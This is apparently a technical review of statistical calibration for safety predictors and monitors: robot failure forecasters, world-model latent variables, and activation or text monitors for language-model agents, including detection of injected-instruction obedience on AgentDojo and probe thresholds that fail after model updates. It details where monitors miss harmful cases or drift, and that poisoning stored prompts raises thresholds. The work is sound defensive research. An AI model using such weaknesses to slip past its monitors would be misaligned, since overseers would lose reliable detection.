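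The evidence also applies only to the controllers that drove the recorded runs. In 2023, predictors trained on data from several controllers were about as accurate as those trained for one. But a new controller might brake where the old one accelerated, so the same frames would be followed by a different outcome. A robot that acts on its own safety predictions has a similar problem, because its response can change the outcome it predicted.

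### Accuracy at longer horizons

The next table compares a monolithic convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies images with the 2025 paper's most advanced composite predictor. The composite predictor represents each frame with entries from a learned codebook and forecasts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. Mao and colleagues count an unsafe moment predicted to be safe as a false positive, but the same error would be a miss for a detector of danger. Calibration error means the expected calibration error after the calibrator has rescaled the scores.

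| Robot, frames ahead | F1, CNN | F1, composite | Unsafe called safe, CNN | Unsafe called safe, composite | Calibration error, CNN | Calibration error, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 27.3% | 18.2% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Racing car, 120 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 39.5% | 27.0% | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Racing car, 180 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 54.1% | 35.7% | 0.009 | <0.001 |
| Cart pole, 10 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
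| Cart pole, 20 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 28.4% | 24.9% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Cart pole, 30 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 34.4% | 28.3% | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Donkey Car, 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 26.4% | 32.1% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Donkey Car, 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 37.2% | 34.7% | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | 0.075 | 0.146 |

At a horizon of 180 frames, the racing car's CNN has a calibration error of only 0.009 but classifies more than half of all unsafe moments as safe. The conformal bound limits only the calibration error, and well-calibrated probabilities can still separate safe and unsafe moments poorly. A team could bound the share of unsafe moments classified as safe by calibrating a threshold on unsafe moments alone, but this would probably cause many false alarms at long horizons.

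Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors outperform monolithic ones at long horizons. On the racing car, this held for the composite predictor with a codebook, but a composite transformer without one had F1 scores of 83.8, 76.6 and 70.2 at the three horizons, all lower than the CNN's. On the Donkey Car, the codebook version matched the CNN's F1 score at the longer horizons but did not beat it.

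In 2023, Mao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with older forecasters. As the prediction horizon grew from 20 to 200 frames, the F1 score on the racing car fell from 96.7 to 72.3 for a monolithic predictor that read latent states, and from 92.8 to 35.9 for a composite predictor. The composite predictor's average conformal bound grew from 0.03 to 0.41. With a bound of 0.41, a prediction of 0.5 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.91, which gives almost no information.

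However, the same paper reports a calibration error of 0.001 for this composite predictor at 200 frames, which cannot be right if the bins were narrow. When predictions match the observed frequency p within narrow bins, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) is about the average of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The predictor's Brier score was 0.427. The wide conformal bound is also evidence of poor calibration, so a safety case shouldn't cite the 0.001 figure.

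### Detectors applied to imagined frames

The evaluator is trained on real frames, but in a composite predictor it is applied to frames generated by the world model. Forecasting errors build up over time, and the generated frames can be blurred or distorted. Mao and colleagues call this mismatch prediction-induced distribution shift.

The evaluator can be wrong even when the forecast is sharp. The latent forecasters learn to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible futures. If a car is equally likely to leave the track on the left and on the right, the average latent state might decode into a car in the middle of the track, which the evaluator would classify as safe.

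Suppose a team bounds a detector's miss rate at 5% by calibrating it on latent states encoded from real frames. The proof requires the new latent state to be exchangeable with the calibration states. An imagined latent state generally isn't, because it comes from the forecaster instead of the encoder. The 5% bound therefore doesn't apply to forecasts, even if the car, the track and the camera stay the same.

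The solution is to calibrate the whole chain. For each calibration run, the team uses the predictor to generate imagined future states from the past frames, then compares its output with what actually happened k frames later. Calibration and deployment then both use imagined states. The safety-chance procedure already works this way, so prediction-induced shift makes its predictions worse and its bounds wider, but the bounds remain valid. Each horizon needs its own calibration because forecasts get worse further into the future.

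In 2025, Mao and colleagues also tried to make the evaluator more robust through unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to new data without labels. For each image, the method creates several altered copies, for example by rotating the image or changing its contrast. It averages the evaluator's probabilities over the copies and takes one training step to make this average more decisive. The adjusted evaluator then classifies the image.

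The researchers labelled 500 strongly shifted forecasts by hand and tested a second set of 500 that mixed shifted and ordinary ones. This table shows the share of unsafe images that the evaluator classified as safe.

| Robot | Real frames | Shifted forecasts | Shifted, adapted | Mixed forecasts | Mixed, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Cart pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
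| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Adaptation helped most on the racing car and made almost no difference on the cart pole's mixed set. This may be because the method assumes the alterations preserve an image's meaning, but rotating a cart-pole image by a few degrees can move the pole across the 6° limit.

The hand labels presumably record what each forecast shows, not what later happened to the car. If the world model predicts that the car stays on the track but the real car leaves it, an evaluator that classifies the forecast as safe is still correct under these labels. The 7.1% therefore doesn't measure the share of future departures from the track that the complete predictor would miss.

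Mao and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed predictor, but adaptation changes the evaluator after calibration. The theorem therefore doesn't support their claim that adaptation lets the system maintain its calibration guarantees as the environment changes. Making the outputs more decisive can also make them overconfident, and the old bound would then be too small. The coverage results don't test this claim either, because they are for a monolithic predictor, which has no adapted evaluator. So far, only experiments support the improvement from adaptation.

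A guarantee would be possible if the evaluator returned to its original weights before each image and the team applied the same adaptation step to the calibration examples. The adaptation would then be part of a fixed procedure, and the team could calibrate the whole chain as before. If the changes instead accumulated from one image to the next, the evaluator would gradually drift away from the calibrated version.

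The interval width for each bin is fixed at calibration, so a conformal interval widens only if the prediction falls into a bin with a larger bound. The paper relies on wider intervals to warn the controller about runs unlike those in training, but the interval will be narrow if the predictor is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar track.

### What a latent variable means

A guarantee that forecasts of "safe" are calibrated doesn't show what any particular latent variable represents, such as distance to the wall. Suppose an engineer rotates the latent space, mixing its 32 variables, and undoes the rotation just before the forecaster and the decoder. Every prediction and conformal bound stays the same, but each variable now measures something different.

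Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define what would be needed. There must be a map v from the latent state z to physical quantities such as position and velocity, and predicting in the latent space must agree with the physics:

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

dyn is the world model's prediction for one time step, and dyn_phys is the true physical change. Converting a latent state to physical quantities and then applying dyn_phys must give the same result as applying dyn first and then converting. The equation has to hold for every latent state, which no finite test can confirm.

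But agreement with physics is not enough to establish what the latent states mean. If a car moves at constant speed, its next position is its current position plus speed times time. This equation still holds if the model adds one metre to every position. Similarly, the digit models in the neuro-symbolic section could misclassify every digit and still get the sums right. Peper and colleagues also describe a training penalty for jerky motion, based on p_t − 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2} for successive positions p. Adding one metre to every position leaves this unchanged too, so detecting the error requires measurements of actual positions.

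*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) uses approximate measurements for this purpose. It assumes that a sensor can place each quantity within an interval, as a GPS receiver might place a car within a few metres. During training, the model receives 50 values sampled from such an interval, and a penalty pulls the latent variable towards their average. The model then predicts the next state using motion equations whose form is known, and learns their unknown constants, such as the mass of the pole.

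In tests on the cart pole, a simulated lunar lander and the Donkey Car, these models predicted physical states up to 30 steps ahead with lower error than the baselines. The most accurate version overall was trained in two stages, first to compress images and then, with a second encoder, to extract the physical quantities. For the cart pole and the lander, the learned constants were close to the true ones.

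The simulated sensor errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, so they tended to cancel out over many frames. A real sensor that always reads half a metre too far to the left would shift the latent variable by the same amount, and the training labels would not reveal it. The main accuracy measure, the root mean square error, is an average over test data, so it shows that the latent variables track the physical quantities but doesn't bound the error in a new prediction.

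### An interval for one physical quantity

Conformal prediction could provide that bound. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a world model has a latent variable meant to represent the distance to a wall, and a fixed formula converts it to metres.

1. Record 199 runs that were not used for training, under the conditions in which the robot will operate.
2. Choose one random moment from each run and measure the true distance d with a trusted instrument such as a laser rangefinder.
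3. Compute the model's estimate d̂ from the camera image and take the error |d − d̂| as the nonconformity score.
4. For 95% coverage, the threshold is again the 190th smallest of the 199 scores. Suppose it is 0.3 metres.

If the model estimates 1.2 metres at a random moment in a new run, the interval is 0.9 to 1.5 metres. It contains the true distance with probability at least 95% if the new run is exchangeable with the other 199. Only overestimates matter for collision avoidance, so the team could use d̂ − d as the score and get a one-sided bound, which would usually be tighter.

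A forecast needs a separate calibration. To bound the distance 60 frames ahead, the team would compare the distance predicted from the imagined state with the distance measured 60 frames later, and the 190th smallest error might be 1.1 metres. To cover all 60 frames at once, the team could score each run by the largest error in its forecast.

These calibrations need measured distances, because labels of "safe" and "unsafe" don't show how far the estimate was from the truth. Interval labels like those in the 2024 study can substitute for exact measurements. If the sensor guarantees that the true distance is between 1.0 and 1.5 metres and the model estimates 1.1, the error is at most 0.4 metres, so the team would use 0.4 as the score. This keeps the 95% guarantee but makes the resulting interval wider. If the sensor's interval misses the true distance 2% of the time, the guarantee falls to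 93%.

Because this coverage is marginal, the interval could still be wrong every time the robot is near a wall, if the robot is rarely near one. Calibrating separately for estimates below one metre would help, but it would require at least 19 runs with such an estimate. It also wouldn't address cases where the robot is near a wall but the model estimates that it is far away. To bound how often that happens, the team would have to collect runs in which the robot really is near a wall and calibrate on those.

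## Alarm thresholds for activation probes on language-model agents

The wall-distance example counted each robot run as one calibration example because moments within a run resemble each other. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps, need the same treatment. A probe that reads an agent's activations at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao asks when a probe's score supports a claim about its false-alarm rate.

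Gao separates three conditions. The calibration data must contain enough harmless cases to certify a threshold. The probe must still detect a useful share of harmful cases at that threshold. Deployment cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A high AUROC does not establish any of these. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which scores every step of an agent's record on four benchmarks, had already shown that a monitor can rank cases well and still give few usable first alerts at a low false-alarm rate.

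The audit covers four data sets, each with its own prediction task:

- Models Under Pressure: does a message describe a high-stakes situation?
- LASR: will Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, refuse a request? The monitor has to predict this before the model writes anything.
- AgentDojo: will an agent built on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output?
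- ST-WebAgentBench: will a browser agent fail at a task in a customer-management program?

In each setting, Gao compared a probe on the activations, a text-only monitor given the same text as the model, and a joint monitor that combines the two. None of them met all three conditions.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose a team scores m harmless calibration cases and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, so the monitor raises an alarm when a new case scores above it. For a given calibration set, this threshold has a fixed but unknown false-alarm rate. The team wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most a chosen limit α.

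Let t be the score that exactly a fraction α of all harmless cases exceed. The false-alarm rate is over budget only if the threshold lies below t, and this happens when fewer than r of the m calibration scores are above t. If the cases are independent, each one scores above t with probability α, so the number that do has a binomial distribution:

P(false-alarm rate > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1

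Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The team uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, where δ is 5% for 95% confidence. Tied scores can only lower the probability, provided a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger an alarm.

The most cautious finite threshold is the highest calibration score, with r = 1. It is too low only if none of the m scores is above t, which has probability (1 − α)^m. This is at most δ when

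m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With fewer cases than this minimum, no finite threshold meets the guarantee, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. The table compares the minimum with the one for ordinary conformal prediction, which bounds the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. The last column gives the number of cases the team needs to lower the threshold to the second-highest score.

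| False-alarm budget | Minimum, average rate | Minimum, 95% confidence | Second-highest score, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |

This bound is older than language-model agents. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, used it for classifiers that must limit one kind of error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Their discussion swaps two minimum sample sizes. The formula gives 29 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.

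They also simulated 1,000 data sets without using the bound. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of its harmless examples triggered an alarm. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

Ordinary conformal prediction has much the same weakness when a team considers only the threshold it has set. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% budget, it uses the fifth-highest score as the threshold, and the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets is 5/101, or about 4.95%. But by the binomial formula, any one calibration set has a 44% chance of giving a rate above 5%. The high-confidence rule uses the second-highest score instead, which lowers this chance to 3.7% and the average rate to about 2%.

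Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a team can get the high-confidence bound by running split conformal prediction at a stricter error level, and that this level approaches the original one as the calibration set grows. A safety case describes one monitor with one threshold, so it will usually need the high-confidence bound.

### Why exchangeability is not enough

The conformal rank argument needs only exchangeable cases, not the independent ones that the binomial count needs. Suppose that harmless attempts always score below 0.2 on half of all tasks and above 0.5 on the other half. A team picks one task at random and calibrates on 59 harmless attempts at it.

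A sixtieth attempt at the same task is exchangeable with the first 59, so it exceeds their highest score with probability at most 1/60. However, if the team happened to pick a low-scoring task, its threshold is below 0.2, and about half of all harmless attempts across tasks will trigger an alarm. The team picks such a task in half of all calibration draws, although it was supposed to have a 95% chance of keeping false alarms within its 5% limit. The guarantee fails because the 59 attempts all come from one task and so count as a single independent case.

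ST-WebAgentBench provides few independent cases. The test set contained 2,237 moments at which the agent was about to act in the browser, but they came from only 173 valid attempts, many of them at variants of the same task. Gao therefore counted each task template once. The calibration set had 23 harmless templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget and the 59 needed for 5%.

The audit's rule set the threshold to infinity at both budgets, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports the resulting absence of false alarms as an abstention rather than a success. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, which would have looked respectable if reported alone.

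The same 23 templates would have been enough for ordinary conformal prediction with a 5% limit on false alarms, which requires only 19. The threshold would have been the highest calibration score, with an average false-alarm rate of 1/24, or about 4%. But there would have been a 0.95²³, or 31%, chance that this threshold's true rate exceeded 5%. Whether 23 templates are enough therefore depends on whether the safety case needs a limit on the average rate or high confidence that the chosen threshold's own rate is within the limit.

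### False alarms per step and per task

Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless ten-step task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The chance is 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for twenty.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Without independence, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if no two ever do. Labelling more steps would improve the estimate of the 5% rate per step, but it would narrow this range only if the team also recorded which steps belonged to which task.

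The remedy is to calibrate on the highest score in each harmless task, as the robot-failure detector in the first section did, but each task then counts only once towards the minimum sample. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, treats each engine's whole trajectory as one example. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, even a bound on the average rate requires 99 calibration engines. *ConfGuard* had 50, so its threshold was infinite and it never triggered. A high-confidence bound would have required 299 engines.

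Gao argues that the unit should be whatever uses up the review budget. If an agent may retry a task several times and a person reviews each alarm, the unit has to include all the attempts. A unit can also be too broad. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that pays invoices, where an attacker needs to change only one field, such as the recipient. A bound on the average error over all fields of a tool call can hold while the error on the recipient field exceeds its limit, so the paper calibrates separately for each type of field.

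### Risk control over a whole output

The audit's any-alarm calibration builds on work that treats one output as the unit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verifier model to score how safe an output looks after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. It sets the threshold either with conformal risk control, which bounds the average false-alarm rate, or with an upper confidence bound that holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The paper assumes exchangeable data for both methods, but the confidence bound needs independent outputs.

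In one experiment, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions to math problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, an older model that solved 26%. Only correct solutions can be used to calibrate a false-alarm threshold, so 100 calibration problems would give about 90 usable examples from Claude and 26 from Mistral. Two other experiments used harmful conversations.

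Both thresholds kept false alarms within their targets in all three experiments, but detection rates depended on the verifier. On FineHarm, where researchers had trained the verifier for this kind of detection, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, monitors using a general-purpose verifier caught fewer than 80%. On the Mistral solutions, replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm target near 30%.

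Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with the more elaborate method in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). After each step, e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one. If this ratio were known exactly, raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α without any calibration data. But the ratio has to be learned, and with Mistral the first version's false-alarm rate exceeded its targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which applies the binomial rule derived above to the highest ratio in each successful attempt, stayed within its targets.

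The simple thresholds detected wrong solutions about as often as the second version of e-valuator, but earlier, after about half of the steps. The timing comparison slightly favours monitors that miss slow-developing errors, because the average delay includes only the errors that each monitor caught.

A team can also bound the miss rate by calibrating on only unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues did this for the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within its target, but strict targets led to many false alarms. They write that e-valuator cannot guarantee a bound on the miss rate, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses in their test would bound misses instead of false alarms.

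### Detection at the certified threshold

Gao bounds false alarms and then measures how many harmful cases the monitor detects. The table gives the results on test data at thresholds calibrated for 95% confidence. ST-WebAgentBench is missing because it had no finite threshold.

| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
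|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text only | 69 | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, text only | 372 | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 100 | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

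Adding activations improved detection in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, detection rose by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on LASR (8 to 14). At the 10% budget, it rose by 8 points on Models Under Pressure, with an interval that included zero, and by 4 points on LASR. Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% budget was still 8 points on the other 762.

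These gains show only that the text-only monitors did not extract all the information available in the text. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so a perfect text classifier could in principle reproduce any probe. On Models Under Pressure, the text-only monitor used just lexical features, so a stronger one might close much of the gap.

Before analyzing operating points, Gao set a minimum detection rate of 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Gao acknowledges that this minimum is a project rule, and a lower rate might be acceptable in a safety case that includes other safeguards. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general, since the four settings are not a random sample of possible uses.

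The result for Models Under Pressure partly reflects its small calibration set. With 69 harmless cases, the threshold for the 5% budget has to be the highest calibration score, and the joint monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless test cases. At the threshold for the 10% budget, it raised false alarms on 2.3% and detected 74.2% of positives. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect at least that many, so the 64% in the first section understates what this monitor could do with more calibration data. More data would help less on LASR, where 372 cases already allow the threshold to be the twelfth-highest score. The main obstacle there is that some harmless requests score as high as the ones the model refuses.

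Choosing a monitor by AUROC can make this overlap worse. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to separate cases only in the region where false alarms are below 10%. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% false-alarm budget it detected 81.1% of positives instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. But a variant for the 5% budget did much worse than the original probe. Gao had also already seen the test results when running these experiments.

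### Ten attempts and too many alarms on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, the agent made ten randomly varying attempts at each test case. The monitor read the activations just after the agent received the tool output containing the hidden instruction. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 usable cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 included both and counted towards both rates.

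A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922. It detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold for the 5% budget and four at the threshold for the 10% budget. The AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts whole cases, which may explain some of the contrast. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. Even so, if the cases were independent, zero detections out of 38 would put the true detection rate below about 8% with 95% confidence, and two more cases would hardly change that bound.

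Using ten attempts per case contributed to the low detection rates because the highest of ten harmless scores is usually higher than a single score, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalibrated the monitors for only the first attempt at each case, the text-only monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. For single attempts, however, the text-only monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94% across ten random seeds, and at the 5% budget, six of the seeds had too few harmless calibration cases for any finite threshold. These figures don't apply to an agent that stops at the first alarm, because the alarm would prevent later attempts.

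AgentDojo also violated the assumption that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. For the 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which gave a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. On the 75 test cases, the activation probe raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and the text-only and joint monitors each raised 15 (20.0%). Under the same-distribution assumption, the expected number would have been about 4, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.2%. The text-only monitor had the same problem, so the cause was probably a difference between the calibration and test cases rather than something specific to activations.

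Gao attributes the excess to a mismatch between the calibration and test distributions, but dependence between cases could also explain it. AgentDojo creates its cases by pairing user tasks with injected instructions, so several cases share a user task and much of their text. The audit kept each user task within one part of the data but treated every case as independent. If scores depend strongly on the user task, 100 harmless cases contain much less information than 100 independent ones, and the chance of 14 false alarms would be higher than 0.2%. The certified bound of 8.9% would also be too low, for the same reason as in the example with 59 attempts at one task.

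At the 5% budget, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms occurred in Slack, a workplace chat program and one of the four test environments. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% in Slack and 2.7% overall. The certified bound applies only to the overall rate, and each environment had too few cases for its own bound.

A team can reduce this kind of mismatch by calibrating the monitor on the traffic it will screen. The protocol in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares two ways to calibrate detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One calibrates on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions, and measures false alarms on other Dolly prompts. The other calibrates and tests on separate sets of messages from real users. The Dolly arrangement can show a false-alarm rate within budget even if real users' messages trigger far more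 alarms. Its 200 prompts are also too few to certify the protocol's 1% budget with 95% confidence, which takes 299.

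## Fixed thresholds after the model or its users change

A threshold calibrated on the right traffic can still go wrong later if the developer updates the model or its users start to write different prompts. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect of updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to an updated version of the model.

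### A 1% threshold after a model update

The study covers 16 updates of open language models with at most 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on two data sets each and the other 14 on one, which gives 18 pairs of an update and a data set, or cells. In each cell, they averaged over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it.

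In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cells. In the second phase, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 cells and fell by more than half in 1. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any cell. The table shows seven of the 18 cells.

| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
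|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
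| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multiples are averages over the splits, so the 17.4 for Mistral differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.

In all ten cells where the false-alarm rate at least doubled, detection also rose, so the problem was extra false alarms. These can be concentrated on particular users. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, the share flagged by a Mistral probe at a nearby layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. In the last row of the table, the updated model's monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before, which is worse for a safety case. An operator who saw only the number of alarms might mistake the drop for an improvement.

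Shire and Kim separate registered results, which test predictions they had recorded in their own repository, from descriptive ones. The counts of 8, 2 and 1 are descriptive, because they chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing the first scores and wrote down this classification of the cells only after all the scores existed. In four of the ten cells where the rate at least doubled, the range across splits also included values below 2.

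Comparing the two phases doesn't establish which kinds of update are riskier, because the starting models and prompt formats also differed. Every first-phase update started from a base model, and the prompts were plain text. Most second-phase updates started from models that were already instruction-tuned, and the prompts were in each model's chat format. The second-phase results also depended on which activations the probes used. When the probes used only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's message, no cell's rate doubled and three fell by more than half. This comparison also changed some of the layers, but it suggests that a team can't predict from someone else's results what an update will do to its own probe.

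### Why the false-positive rate moves and AUROC doesn't

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with a two-moment model, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and are μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 1% of them lie above a threshold of 2.33. An update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The old threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and about 6.4% of harmless scores lie above it. The change in the mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the change in the standard deviation alone would have raised it to 2.6%.

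Suppose that harmful prompts had a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, and that the update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. The prompts keep the same ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But at the old threshold, detection rises from 75% to 93% and false alarms rise from 1% to 6.4%. A team that tracked only AUROC and detection would conclude that the update had improved its monitor.

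Before any second-phase evaluation scores existed, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that the two-moment model would match the change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90.5%, but the rate hardly changed in most combinations, which made it easier to match. Of the 22 combinations where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model matched 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only the mean to change. The model uses the scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains a change that has already happened and can't forecast the effect of the next update.

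Safety training may push harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on preferences about safe answers. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6% with the general data and 21% with the safety data. Shire and Kim had predicted that the safety data would do more damage, and this held after 25, 100 and 400 steps. They registered that prediction before the safety training began, but only by about a minute according to their own clocks. They had also predicted that damage would grow with more training, but it was greatest after 25 steps. They trained each version only once, so another run might give different figures.

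### Checking the threshold without new labels

After an update, a team can pass its stored harmless prompts through the new model and see how their scores have changed. Shire and Kim estimate the share of scores above the old threshold from their mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution. They flag a change if this share has at least doubled or fallen to half or less.

They tested the estimate on 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from the first phase. A combination counted as damaged if the actual rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. The estimate flagged 91.8% of the damaged combinations and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged combinations. Its two criteria, a drop of at least 0.05 or a value below 0.70, come from an earlier benchmark by Duan. These percentages are descriptive too.

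Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update worked about as well. It flagged 93.6% of the damaged combinations, cleared 88.6% of the others and required no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The count is still sometimes wrong because 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten, so a few prompts can change whether the rate appears to have doubled.

More general tests for change were less useful. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions of scores, flagged 96.6% of the damaged combinations but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones. Similarity between the old and new activations was also misleading. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 at every layer, but the false-positive rate tripled.

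If a team promises a 1% rate in its safety case, it can't rely on a check designed to detect a doubling, because a rate of 1.8% would often pass. Resetting the threshold after every update avoids this problem and takes little extra work, since the team has already computed the new scores.

### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim reset the threshold by passing 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a value that at most 1% of the prompts' scores reached. In all nine first-phase cells, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This result is descriptive, but the rank argument predicts it, because the stored and test prompts came from random splits of the same pool.

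The reset has a finite-sample guarantee for the average rate when the prompts are exchangeable and no scores are tied, although the researchers describe it as lacking one. With 1,000 such prompts, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score and the average rate is 10/1,001, just below 1%.

To be 95% confident in the particular threshold it deploys, the team would need independent prompts and would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, according to the order-statistic bound from the previous section. The average rate would then be about 0.5%.

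Both bounds require scores from the updated model and harmless prompts from the population that now uses it. The developer must also not have trained the update on those prompts, because the updated model is part of the detector. Such overlap can easily happen with public data. One set of conversations that Shire and Kim used for fine-tuning contained 763 of their own evaluation prompts. If any of these conditions fails, the reset gives only an estimate of the threshold, though it may be a good one. The team must also be able to trust the stored prompts, because anyone who can add high-scoring ones can raise the threshold.

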